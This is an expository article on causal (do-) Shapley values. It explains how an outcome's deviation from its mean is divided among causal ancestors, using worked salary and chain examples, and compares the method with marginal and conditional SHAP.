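# Causal Shapley values: dividing an outcome's deviation from its mean among its causes

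## What question do causal Shapley values answer, and on what ideas do they rest?

Causal Shapley values are a method for explaining why a variable took an unusual value in one case. The variable may be a real outcome, such as a person's salary, or the output of a machine-learning model. The method divides the difference between the outcome and its mean among the outcome's causes, giving each cause a positive or negative share. It combines the theory of interventions, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for reasoning about cause and effect, with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners.

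Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use salaries as their example. Suppose an employee earns more than the mean, is older than most of her colleagues, has a degree, and holds a senior post. Her age, education and seniority plausibly all affect her pay, but people also gain degrees and rank as they get older, and a degree helps them reach a senior post. How much of the gap between her salary and the mean is due to her age, how much to her education, and how much to her seniority?

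The question is about this one employee's salary, not what affects salaries in general. A cause can strongly affect salaries across a workforce and still explain little about the salary of an employee for whom its value is typical.

### A causal model of the salary

To answer, one must first say what causes what. A structural causal model does this with a set of equations, one for each variable, which give the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for whatever else affects the variable and does not appear in the model. Parafita and colleagues reduce every variable in the salary example to two values, 0 and 1. If a 1 means "older", "has a degree", "senior" and "highly paid", their equations give the following chances of a 1:

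- age: 0.25
- education: 0.25 + 0.5 × age
- seniority: 0.1 + 0.25 × age + 0.5 × education
- salary: 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority

An older employee therefore has a degree with probability 0.75 and a younger one with probability 0.25. We can picture the noise term of education as a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each employee, who has a degree if the number is below her probability. Once every noise term has a value, the equations determine the other variables. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) gives a general definition with the same parts: observed variables, unobserved disturbances, a probability distribution over the disturbances, and one function for each observed variable, which is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the disturbances.

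The causal graph is the diagram of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the salary example, arrows run from age to education and seniority, from education to seniority and salary, and from seniority to salary. The absence of an arrow from age to salary represents the assumption that the firm does not pay people for age itself. Age is still an ancestor of salary, because arrows lead from it to salary through education and seniority.

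These equations imply that 37.5% of employees have a degree, 35% are senior and 39.25% are highly paid. The employee in question has a 1 on every variable. For someone with a degree and a senior post the chance of high pay is 0.9, so the gap to divide among her three traits is 0.9 − 0.3925 = 0.5075. (Her salary variable is in fact 1. The last 0.1 comes from the noise term of salary, and none of the three traits accounts for it.)

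### Observing a degree and granting one

In a hypothetical workforce of 800 employees who follow these equations exactly, 150 of the 200 older employees have a degree, and so do 150 of the 600 younger ones. Half of the graduates are older, compared with a quarter of the workforce. Learning only that an employee has a degree therefore raises the probability that she is older from 0.25 to 0.5.

Now suppose that the firm grants a degree to an employee picked at random. Her chance of being older stays at 0.25, because the degree does not change her age. Her chance of being senior rises, because education is a cause of seniority.

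Pearl's do-operator expresses the second situation. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the model's equation for X with X = x. In the graph, this removes every arrow into X and keeps every arrow out of it, so only descendants of X can change. Galles and Pearl illustrate the contrast with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it has probably not rained, but not if they turned it on themselves.

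The difference also has a simple algebraic form. If the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint probability of the four variables is a product with one factor per variable:

P(a, e, s, y) = P(a) · P(e | a) · P(s | a, e) · P(y | e, s)

The intervention do(E = 1) removes the factor P(e | a) and sets e to 1 in the remaining factors. It leaves P(a), the age distribution, unchanged. Conditioning on E = 1 keeps P(e | a) and rescales the product of the factors, which shifts weight towards the age group in which degrees are common. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the two operations have similar notation even though acting and observing are fundamentally different.

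The chance of a high salary is 0.8175 among employees observed to have a degree and about 0.799 among employees given a degree by intervention. The observed figure is higher because graduates tend to be older, and age makes seniority more likely through a path that doesn't involve education. The difference here is under two percentage points, but a stronger common cause can make it large, and the observed association can even have the opposite sign from the true effect.

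Interventions alone do not divide the gap, because their effects overlap. Setting only age to 1 raises the chance of high pay by 0.3, setting only education to 1 raises it by about 0.406, and setting only seniority to 1 raises it by 0.195. These effects sum to about 0.901, far more than the gap of 0.5075. Age affects pay only through education and seniority, so it adds 0.3 if age is set first and nothing if it is set last. Because a cause's contribution depends on which other causes have already been set, dividing the gap also requires a rule for how much each cause gets.

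### The Shapley value

Shapley met the same difficulty in cooperative game theory. In a cooperative game, players from a set N of n players can form coalitions, and a function v gives the amount v(S) that the members of each coalition S can earn on their own. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the amount i adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which usually differs from one coalition to the next. Shapley's solution was to imagine the players arriving one at a time in a random order, and to credit each player with the average amount they add on arrival, taken over all equally likely orders.

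Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, works through a market in gloves. In a very small version, one person (L) owns a left glove and two people (R1 and R2) each own a right glove. A matching pair sells for one dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | L adds | R1 adds | R2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
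| L, R1, R2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L, R2, R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R1, L, R2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, R2, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, L, R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2, R1, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The owner of the scarce glove gets two thirds of the dollar. The other two get a sixth each, since either could have completed the pair.

Many of these orders repeat the same comparison. What R1 adds depends only on who has already arrived, and not on the sequence in which they came. One can therefore replace the average over orders with a weighted sum over coalitions:

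φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out player i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Four coalitions leave out R1. The empty coalition and the pair of L and R2 each have weight 1/3, while L alone and R2 alone each have weight 1/6. R1 adds a dollar only when it joins L alone, so the sum is again 1/6.

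The Shapley value has four properties that together single it out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount, Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅), the score of the empty coalition, is zero in an ordinary game. In the glove market 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1.
- Symmetry: players who add the same to every coalition get the same share. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ, as with the two owners of right gloves.
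- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0. A bystander with no glove would be such a player.
- Linearity: φᵢ(αv₁ + βv₂) = αφᵢ(v₁) + βφᵢ(v₂) for any two games v₁ and v₂ with the same players. If a pair of gloves sold for ten dollars, every share would be ten times as large, and if the same three people also traded shoes, each person's share in the two markets together would be the sum of the separate shares.

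Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all of these properties. (Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value* gives the original list, which has three axioms because the first covers both efficiency and the null player.) How much this uniqueness matters depends on how compelling one finds the properties, and some are more compelling than others. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers additivity, the core of linearity, the property with the least normative content, since it makes the solution simple to compute but is hard to present as a requirement of fairness. Serrano also reports that the economist H. Peyton YoungRderived the same formula in 1985 without additivity or the null-player property. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and required that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions.

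Within any single order, the contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), because each player's contribution is measured from the total that the previous player left. Efficiency therefore holds under any weighting of the orders, as do linearity and the null-player property. Symmetry requires equal weights, and it is disputed when the players are causes and some of them come before others.

### How the two ideas meet

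Causal Shapley values treat the target's ancestors as players. A coalition's score is the expected value of the target when an intervention sets the coalition's members to their observed values. The empty coalition's score is therefore the target's mean, and the full coalition's score is the expected outcome with every ancestor at its observed value. Shapley's formula divides the difference between these two scores among the ancestors. For the employee above, education receives about 0.2563, age 0.1406 and seniority 0.1106, which sum to the gap of 0.5075. Age receives a share even though the firm pays nothing for age directly, because age contributed to the degree and the senior post.

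Two causes can receive different shares even if they enter a function in the same way. For example, a target might be the sum of two independent causes, each equal to 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, so their means are 1.9 and 1.1. When both are 2, the first receives a share of 0.1 and the second a share of 0.9. Some critics regarded results of this kind as a breach of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value farther from its own mean contributes more to the deviation of the sum, and that symmetry holds where it should, between players who add the same amount to every coalition. Their reply seems right if the aim is to explain a deviation from the mean.

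Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Causal Shapley Values*, to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Shapley values were already popular for this purpose, but the usual versions did not account for how one feature causes another. Heskes and colleagues also give a psychological reason for measuring from a baseline. According to norm theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and the average over features whose values are still unknown serves as that alternative.

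*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from predictions to real outcomes. Its example is a video-streaming company that wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other factors each contribute to whether customers stay. An analyst can feed a model any combination of inputs and read off the result, but can't do the same with customers. The effects of interventions must instead be inferred from a causal graph and data on what customers happened to do. If the target is a model's output, the problem reduces to the earlier one for predictions.

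### The names

Jung and colleagues called their quantity the do-Shapley value to make clearer that its definition relies on do-interventions, and noted that Heskes and colleagues had proposed the same equation. Parafita and colleagues write "do-SHAP", after SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's 2017 method for explaining model predictions with Shapley values. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, treat "do-Shapley value" and "causal Shapley value" as synonyms.

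*cc-Shapley* (2026) uses the name "do-Shapley value" when the target is a real outcome and "causal Shapley value" when it is a model's output. The formula is the same, but the choice of target can change the answer. Suppose a model predicts people's salaries from the size of their homes and other features. A larger home is mostly an effect of a high salary, so home size receives no share of the actual salary. It can receive a large share of the predicted salary, however, because it is an input to the model and therefore a cause of the prediction.

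The name "interventional Shapley value" is also confusing, because it refers to the marginal Shapley value, which ignores the links between features in the world. Janzing and colleagues considered interventions on the inputs of a computer program, not on the features of a person. Inside the program no input affects another, so setting one leaves the rest unchanged, and the expected output under intervention is an average over the ordinary distribution of the remaining inputs. This average yields the marginal Shapley value. Heskes and colleagues called their proposal "causal" because "interventional" was already taken. The documentation of the SHAP software still lists "interventional" among the settings of its explainer for tree-based models, and describes it as handling dependent features by the rules of causal inference. A user who selects it for the salary example will get marginal values,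 in which age has a share of exactly zero.

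## How is a deviation split among the causal ancestors?

Suppose a target Y has ancestors X₁, …, Xₙ, which took the values x₁, …, xₙ in the case at hand. For any coalition S of these ancestors, let s stand for the observed values of its members. The coalition's score is then

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

The variables outside S still follow their own equations, so those that depend on a member of S respond to the intervention.

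With these scores in Shapley's formula, the share of Xᵢ is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[Y | do(S = s, Xᵢ = xᵢ)] − E[Y | do(S = s)] )

where the sum runs over all coalitions that leave out Xᵢ. In the salary example, setting age to 1 raises the chance of high pay by 0.3 on its own, by about 0.056 on top of education, by 0.1875 on top of seniority, and by nothing on top of both. The weights for three players are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the weighted sum is age's share of 0.1406.

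### A chain with two causes

A smaller model makes every step visible. In the chain A → B → Y, A has mean zero and the other two variables follow the equations

- B = 2A + noise
- Y = 3B + noise

Both noise terms are independent of each other and of A, and both have mean zero, so B and Y have mean zero too. The observed values are a = 1, b = 3 and y = 10. The expected value of B when A is 1 is 2, so B's noise term must have been 1. The expected value of Y when B is 3 is 9, so Y's noise term was also 1.

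There are four coalitions to score:

- v(∅) = 0, because without any intervention Y has mean zero.
- v(A) = 6. With A at 1, B averages 2 and Y averages 6. The observed 3 for B plays no part here, because B is outside the coalition and only its average response to A counts.
- v(B) = 9, which is three times the observed value of B.
- v(A, B) = 9. The intervention on B cuts the arrow from A, so A has no remaining route to Y.

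The two causes can arrive in two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B, A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A therefore receives 3 and B receives 6. The observed outcome was 10, and the remaining 1 is Y's noise term, which is not a player.

B receives all 3 units that its own noise term of 1 contributed to Y, plus half of the 6 units that started at A and reached Y through B. A receives the other 3. For a linear chain with B = αA + noise, Y = βB + noise and all means zero, Heskes and colleagues showed that A receives ½αβa and B receives βb − ½αβa. A's share does not depend on B's value. Had B been 0 instead of 3, A would still have received 3, and B would have received −3 because it cancelled the rise in Y that A normally causes.

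Both rows of the table sum to 9, as efficiency requires. If the variables of any model arrive in the order X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, their contributions are

[v(X₁) − v(∅)] + [v(X₁, X₂) − v(X₁)] + … + [v(X₁, …, Xₙ) − v(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)]

The intermediate scores cancel, so in every order the sum telescopes to the same total:

Σφᵢ = E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y]

The cancellation works for any scores, including wrong ones, so a correct total is not evidence that the causal model is right. An analyst who mistakenly drew the arrow from B to A would conclude that setting A has no effect on Y. They would then assign shares of 0 to A and 9 to B, which also sum to 9.

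### Why a variable that is not an ancestor gets nothing

Suppose the chain has a fourth variable, C, which is a side effect of B. C may correlate strongly with Y because B causes both, but no path of arrows leads from C to Y, so C's causal Shapley value is zero.

With all the noise terms fixed, we can compute Y from its direct causes, those from their own direct causes, and so on back to variables that an intervention has fixed or that depend on noise alone. This calculation uses only the equations of Y and its ancestors. C is not an ancestor of Y, so replacing C's equation with C = c cannot change Y. This holds for every setting of the noise terms, so the mean of Y doesn't change either, whichever other variables are in the coalition. Therefore v(S ∪ {C}) = v(S) for every S, and every term in the formula for C's share is zero.

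The argument does not require the noise terms to be independent, so it holds even with hidden confounders. Parafita and colleagues prove the same proposition from the graph, using a rule of do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions.

Including C as a player would not change the other shares either. When C is removed from every order of arrival, A and B still contribute the same amounts, and their two orders remain equally likely. An analyst can therefore exclude all non-ancestors at the start.

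An ancestor's share can also be zero in a particular case. If A had taken its mean value of 0, its share in the chain would have been 0, even though A is a cause of Y. A zero share may mean that a variable has no influence on the target, or that its influence made no difference in that case.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) reports some results that look like counterexamples. For the chain X → M → Y, it computes causal Shapley values for M with Y among the candidate causes, and Y receives 0.125 even though it is an effect of M. These values divide the best prediction of M from X and Y, which is 0.5X + 0.5Y in the paper's model, rather than M itself. Y receives a share because it is an input to this prediction, just as home size was an input to the predicted salary.

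### The four axioms

Shapley's formula was designed for dividing money, so applying it to causes needs a justification. Jung and colleagues justify it by listing four properties that a measure of causal contribution should have and proving that only the causal Shapley value has all four. They measure Y from its mean, so that E[Y] = 0, which only shifts the scale. In the formulas below, w stands for the observed values of any set of other causes, possibly none.

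- Perfect assignment: the shares add up to the expected outcome when all causes are set, Σφᵢ = E[Y | do(x)].
- Causal irrelevance: if P(y | do(xᵢ, w)) = P(y | do(w)) for every y and every w, then φᵢ = 0.
- Causal symmetry: if P(y | do(xᵢ, w)) = P(y | do(xⱼ, w)) for every y and every w that leaves out both variables, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Causal approximation: for some positive and bounded weights ω(S), the shares minimise Σ ω(S) · ( E[Y | do(S = s)] − Σφᵢ )², where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S and the inner one over the members of S.

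The first three are causal versions of efficiency, the null-player property and symmetry. The fourth replaces linearity and is meant to make the sum of any group's shares a rough guide to the effect of setting that group.

In the chain, the fourth axiom sets three targets: φ_A should be close to 6, φ_B close to 9, and φ_A + φ_B close to 9. No pair of numbers can meet all three. If one insists on the total, then φ_B = 9 − φ_A. With equal weights on the two single causes, the quantity to minimise is

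(6 − φ_A)² + (9 − φ_B)² = (6 − φ_A)² + φ_A²

which is smallest at φ_A = 3. The shares are again 3 and 6. Each misses its target by 3, so the guide is very rough here. Someone who wants to know what setting B alone would do should look at v(B) = 9 and not at B's share.

Read literally, the fourth axiom contradicts the first in this chain. The calculation above held the total fixed, but this axiom's bounded weights make the total one more target that the shares may miss. With equal weights on all three targets, the best fit is 4 for A and 7 for B, which sum to 11. No positive, bounded weights give 3 and 6, because when the total is exact, the only errors are those for A alone and B alone, and allowing a small error in the total always improves the fit.

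The repair is to give the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, as in the least-squares form of the Shapley value that the SHAP software uses, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Infinite weights act as a constraint that forces the shares to add up to the exact total. Jung and colleagues cite the same least-squares result in their proof, but they need only the fact that each share is a linear function of the coalition scores, which remains true under the constraint.

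### Why only one division satisfies them

The uniqueness argument is short for a chain A → B → Y. If we measure Y from its mean, then v(∅) = 0. In such a chain, v(A, B) always equals v(B), so only two scores remain, v(A) and v(B).

1. By causal approximation, A's share is a linear function of the scores, φ_A = p·v(A) + q·v(B), with the same p and q for every chain.
2. By causal irrelevance, q = 0. If A has no effect on B, then v(A) = 0 and A must receive nothing, however large v(B) is.
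3. By perfect assignment, B receives the rest, φ_B = v(B) − p·v(A).
4. By causal symmetry, p = ½. In some chains, setting A has exactly the same effect as setting B, so v(A) = v(B), and the two shares are equal only if p is one half.

Jung and colleagues give an example of the kind of chain required for the last step. Its variables are all binary, and B is 1 whenever A is 1. If both are observed at 1, setting A to 1 always makes B equal to 1, just as setting B to 1 would.

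The general proof is similar. Linearity makes each share a weighted sum of scores. Irrelevance pairs the scores so that each share depends only on marginal contributions. Symmetry then makes the weight of a contribution depend only on the size of the coalition, and perfect assignment leaves only Shapley's weights. Jung and colleagues prove these steps using artificial models in which Y is 1 if an intervention has set every member of some group T to 1, and 0 otherwise.

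Shapley's original proof, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, relies on games of the same all-or-nothing kind. In such a game the members of T must split the prize equally, and everyone else gets nothing. Any value function is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines how to split it. The scores in the running example break down into weights of 6 for A alone, 9 for B alone, and −6 for the pair. The −6 corrects a double count, because the 6 units of A's effect that pass through B are included in both v(A) and v(B). Splitting the −6 equally leaves 6 − 3 = 3 for A and 9 − 3 = 6 for B.

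### What the theorem justifies

In the running example alone, the first three axioms require only that the shares sum to 9, so they would allow a division of 9 and 0 or of 1 and 8. The halves come from requiring one linear rule for every model, including those in which the two causes have identical effects. The division therefore depends heavily on causal symmetry. Someone who thinks a first cause deserves full credit for whatever it sets in motion, and would give A all 6 units, has to reject this axiom.

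Two of the four axioms contain the value function without naming it, although Jung and colleagues regard the theorem as significant because the axioms do not prescribe one. Perfect assignment fixes the total as E[Y | do(x)], and causal approximation makes E[Y | do(S = s)] the target for every group. Replacing the interventions in all four axioms with ordinary conditioning would, by the same reasoning, single out the conditional Shapley value, which scores a group by the mean of Y among cases where its members have the observed values. Sarpong and Commey similarly point out that the uniqueness results behind SHAP hold once someone has chosen a value function, but do not determine which one to choose.

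Causal irrelevance and causal symmetry compare whole distributions of Y, so they would hold equally well for a measure that divided the chance of Y exceeding 10, or the median of Y. Jung and colleagues note that their method works for any function of the distribution under intervention, and that they chose the mean because it is common in practice.

So the theorem will persuade someone who already wants to divide a difference in means under intervention, but it gives no reason to want that quantity divided. The second axiom, that a variable with no effect on the outcome should get no credit, is plausible whatever one thinks of means or squared errors, and it is enough to rule out conditional Shapley values. Jung and colleagues show this with two variables that are always equal because of a hidden common cause, where only the second affects Y. The first still receives a non-zero conditional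 value, because observing it reveals the second.

Urbaniak and colleagues start instead from the idea of scoring how responsible each cause was for the outcome, and they argue that such a score should distinguish a direct cause from one that acts only through it. In their chain X → M → Y, each variable equals the one before it plus noise, and all three have mean 0.5. When all three are observed at 1, X and M each have a causal Shapley value of 0.25. Their alternative, probabilistic causal impact, compares how far Y would move from its observed value if a cause took other values with how far Y would move if the cause kept its value. In its simplest version, M scores 0.283 and X scores 0.249. X scores lower because when only X is held at its observed value, the noise in M also varies, which makes Y less predictable. Causal Shapley values do not reflect this difference because they depend only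 on means.

How serious this objection is depends on the purpose. Urbaniak and colleagues concede that ranking M above X is a convention, and that a measure with the opposite ranking would be equally principled. Their second example shows the disagreement more clearly. When all three variables equal their means, every causal Shapley value is zero, but their measure still gives M 0.189 and X 0.154. They accept that zero is the right answer to a question about deviations from the mean. But they object that people who ask what was responsible for an outcome are often asking a different question, to which the uniqueness theorem is irrelevant.

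### Giving shares to only some of the causes

The axioms also don't determine which variables should be players. An analyst may want to divide the deviation among only a few of them, perhaps because only those can be influenced. Jung and colleagues mention someone who thinks indirect causes should receive nothing and so includes only the direct causes of Y.

In their procedure, the analyst first projects the causal graph onto the chosen players and the target, removing the other variables but recording the connections that ran through them. An arrow joins one remaining variable to another if the original graph had a directed path from the first to the second on which every variable in between was removed. If a removed variable influenced two remaining ones along such paths, the analyst marks a hidden confounder between them. The analyst then computes causal Shapley values on the projected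 graph, using coalitions of the chosen players only. By the same theorem, the result is the only division among those players that satisfies the axioms.

The projection changes which coalitions enter the average, but not the score of any coalition. A removed variable still follows its equation, like any variable outside a coalition.

In the salary example, suppose only the two direct causes, education and seniority, are players. Age becomes a hidden confounder of the two in the projected graph. The analyst should still keep age in the data, because without it the data would not determine the effect of education on seniority. The shares change as follows:

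| Cause | Share with three players | Share with two players |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1406 | – |
| Education | 0.2563 | 0.3594 |
| Seniority | 0.1106 | 0.1481 |
| Total | 0.5075 | 0.5075 |

The total is the same because both direct causes are still players, and together they determine the chance of high pay. About three quarters of age's former share goes to education and the rest goes to seniority.

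Removing a direct cause can change the total as well. In the chain A → B → Y, projecting out B leaves a single arrow from A to Y. The only scores are then v(∅) = 0 and v(A) = 6, so A receives 6. The total falls from 9 to 6 because the 3 units from B's own noise term are now part of the noise in Y. Two analysts who agree on every equation can therefore report shares of 3 and 6 for A because only one of them counts B as a player.

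## How do causal Shapley values differ from ordinary SHAP values?

SHAP values and causal Shapley values come from the same averaging formula. They differ only in the value function, and there only in how the features outside a coalition behave. Let f be a model's prediction function, x_S the observed values of the features in coalition S, and X_R the remaining features. The three candidates are:

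- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]
- causal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The marginal function draws X_R, the features outside the coalition, from their overall distribution, regardless of the coalition's values. The conditional function draws them from cases in which the coalition has its observed values, and the causal function draws them from the distribution that would result if someone set the coalition to those values. All three functions give the mean prediction for the empty coalition and f(x) for the full one, so the resulting Shapley values always sum to f(x) minus the mean prediction.

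"Ordinary SHAP" can mean either conditional or marginal Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function, but KernelSHAP, their algorithm for arbitrary models, approximates it by treating features as independent, and so returns marginal values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tabulate such mismatches between a method's definition and what it computes in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, has both an "interventional" and a "path-dependent" setting. The path-dependent setting estimates conditional values from the number of training examples that went down each branch.

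In the salary example the three kinds all differ. Suppose a model has learned the firm's pay rule exactly, so that it predicts a chance of high pay of 0.1 + 0.5 × education + 0.3 × seniority. For the older, senior employee with a degree, the shares are:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.1148 | 0.1406 |
| Education | 0.3125 | 0.2075 | 0.2563 |
| Seniority | 0.1950 | 0.1852 | 0.1106 |
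| Total | 0.5075 | 0.5075 | 0.5075 |

Age has no marginal share because the pay rule doesn't contain it. Seniority's conditional share is much larger than its causal share because learning that an employee is senior raises the probability that she has a degree from 0.375 to about 0.78, while promoting her would not change whether she has one.

### Reversing an arrow

The chain A → B → Y shows which of the three depend on the direction of cause and effect. Take the model f = 3B, which receives both A and B as inputs but uses only B. With a = 1 and b = 3 it predicts 9, against a mean of 0. Any coalition that contains B scores 9 under all three value functions, so only the score of A alone can differ:

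- marginal: v(A) = 3 · E[B] = 0, so A receives 0 and B receives 9
- conditional: v(A) = 3 · E[B | A = 1] = 6, so A receives 3 and B receives 6
- causal: v(A) = 3 · E[B | do(A = 1)] = 6, so A again receives 3 and B receives 6

Now suppose B causes A instead. If A and the noise term of B are both normal with variance 1 in the original model, then B has variance 5. The reversed equation A = 0.4B + noise, with a noise variance of 0.2, produces the same joint distribution of A and B, so no number of samples from that distribution is enough to tell which variable causes the other.

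The marginal and conditional values stay the same because both depend only on f and the joint distribution. The causal values change to 0 and 9, which an analyst would also get by mistakenly reversing the arrow in the original chain.

### Four causal structures, one data set

Heskes and colleagues extended this comparison to four structures with the same joint distribution of two features. In each, a linear model uses only the second feature, called B here:

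- Chain: A causes B. The season affects the temperature, from which the model predicts bicycle rentals.
- Fork: B causes A. The season again affects the temperature, but the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- Confounder: a hidden common cause affects both. A genetic predisposition leads to obesity and to sleep apnoea, and the model predicts hours of sleep from the apnoea.
- Cycle: obesity and sleep apnoea each make the other worse.

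With the numbers of the running example, A and B receive these shares:

| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 and 9 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Fork | 0 and 9 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 9 |
| Confounder | 0 and 9 | 3 and 6 | 0 and 9 |
| Cycle | 0 and 9 | 3 and 6 | 3 and 6 |

The last row depends on an assumption about what an intervention does in a cycle. Heskes and colleagues treat the data as the equilibrium of a process in which the two features keep influencing each other. If someone holds A at 1, B settles at the level it usually has when A is 1.

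Heskes and colleagues call the split of 0 and 9 "direct". They call the split of 3 and 6 "evenly split" because A and B each get half of the 6 units that reach the prediction from A through B. In their third pattern, "root cause", A gets all 6 of those units and B gets the other 3. This pattern arises only in the chain, and only with asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

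In each row, the causal values match either the marginal or the conditional values. Heskes and colleagues prove more generally that causal values equal marginal ones if hidden common causes account for all the links between features, and equal conditional ones if mutual influence accounts for all of them. Anyone who reads ordinary SHAP values as effects in the world is therefore making a causal assumption, even without drawing a graph. With marginal values, they assume that no feature affects any other. With conditional values, they assume, roughly, that each feature affects all those correlated with it. Neither assumption holds in the salary example, where age affects education but not the reverse.

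### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can change a prediction in two ways: the model may use its value, or it may change other features that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by adding an intermediate step to each marginal contribution. Suppose the members of S have arrived and feature Xᵢ arrives next. Its total contribution is

E[f | do(s, xᵢ)] − E[f | do(s)]

In the intermediate step, the model receives xᵢ as an input, but the other left-out features keep the distribution they had before anyone set Xᵢ. Write f(xᵢ) for the prediction with that input fixed. Then

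- direct effect = E[f(xᵢ) | do(s)] − E[f | do(s)]
- indirect effect = E[f(xᵢ) | do(s, xᵢ)] − E[f(xᵢ) | do(s)]

The intermediate terms cancel, so the two parts add up to the total. Averaging each part over all orders splits the whole share.

In the chain with f = 3B, if A is added first, setting A = 1 in the model while B keeps its old distribution does not change the prediction, so A's direct effect is 0. Letting B respond to A raises B's mean from 0 to 2, which raises the mean prediction by 6. This is A's indirect effect. Adding B then contributes a direct effect of 3. If B is added first, it has a direct effect of 9, and A has no direct or indirect effect. Averaged over the two orders, A's share is 3, all of it indirect, and B's share is 6, all of it direct.

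The indirect part of a marginal Shapley value is always zero, because the value function draws the left-out features from the same distribution whether or not Xᵢ has been set. The formula for the indirect effect therefore subtracts two equal terms.

In the salary example, age's causal share of 0.1406 is all indirect, seniority's 0.1106 is all direct, and education's 0.2563 is 0.2188 direct plus 0.0375 indirect. Education's direct part is smaller than its marginal share of 0.3125 because age comes before education in half of the orders, and the probability of a degree is then already 0.75, which leaves less for the degree itself to add. Subtracting a marginal value from a causal one therefore doesn't give the indirect effect. For education it would give about −0.056, which has the wrong sign.

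The decomposition does not separate indirect routes. Age affects pay through education, through seniority, and through education and then seniority, but the decomposition combines these indirect effects into a single number. A conference reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues called the decomposition inspiring but objected that it is not obvious how to divide an influence among many paths.

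### The argument for marginal values

The model f = 3B gives the same prediction whatever number you enter for A, yet A has a causal share of 3. This looks like an error to someone who wants to know how the program works. The main argument for calling it an error is the one Janzing and colleagues use to derive marginal values from interventions on a program's inputs.

They represent each feature by two variables, the true feature of a person or object and the input that the algorithm receives. Normally the two are equal, because someone copies the true values into the program. An intervention on an input breaks this copying step and changes nothing else. If a clerk types the wrong age into a form, the employee doesn't lose her degree, and the program still receives the correct entry for education. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among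 them:

E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. It follows from applying Pearl's rules to a graph with arrows from each true feature to its input and from the inputs to the output. This result holds regardless of how the true features affect one another.

This approach has three advantages. It assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true by construction, whereas a causal graph of the outside world may be wrong or disputed. An analyst can carry out the interventions by running the program again with different inputs. An input that the program does not use always receives a value of zero.

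Janzing and colleagues use two features that are always equal, much as Jung and colleagues did, to show that conditional values lack this last property. Causal values lack it too, as A's share of 3 shows. This does not contradict the null-player property, which concerns the coalition scores, not whether f uses an input.

The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add less support for marginal Shapley values. They fitted or constructed linear models, some with simulated features and some with smartphone recordings of human activity, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value fell from the "true" contribution of each feature. The marginal values came closer. But they defined the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The comparison therefore shows that software can estimate this quantity well,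 but not that it is the right measure of a feature's contribution.

### The reply

Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation but choose not to separate inputs from features. They object that marginal values leave out root causes whose effects are mainly indirect, such as genetic markers, and that people do not assign causes in this way.

They also argue that marginal values compare a feature with the wrong norm. On an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13 °C, a marginal explanation gives the temperature the same share of the predicted bicycle rentals, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and mild for winter. Similarly, in the salary model, a younger colleague with the same degree and post as the older employee has the same predicted chance of high pay and the same marginal shares. Her causal shares are −0.0469 for age, 0.3938 for education and 0.1606 for seniority. Her degree receives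 more credit because few employees of her age have one.

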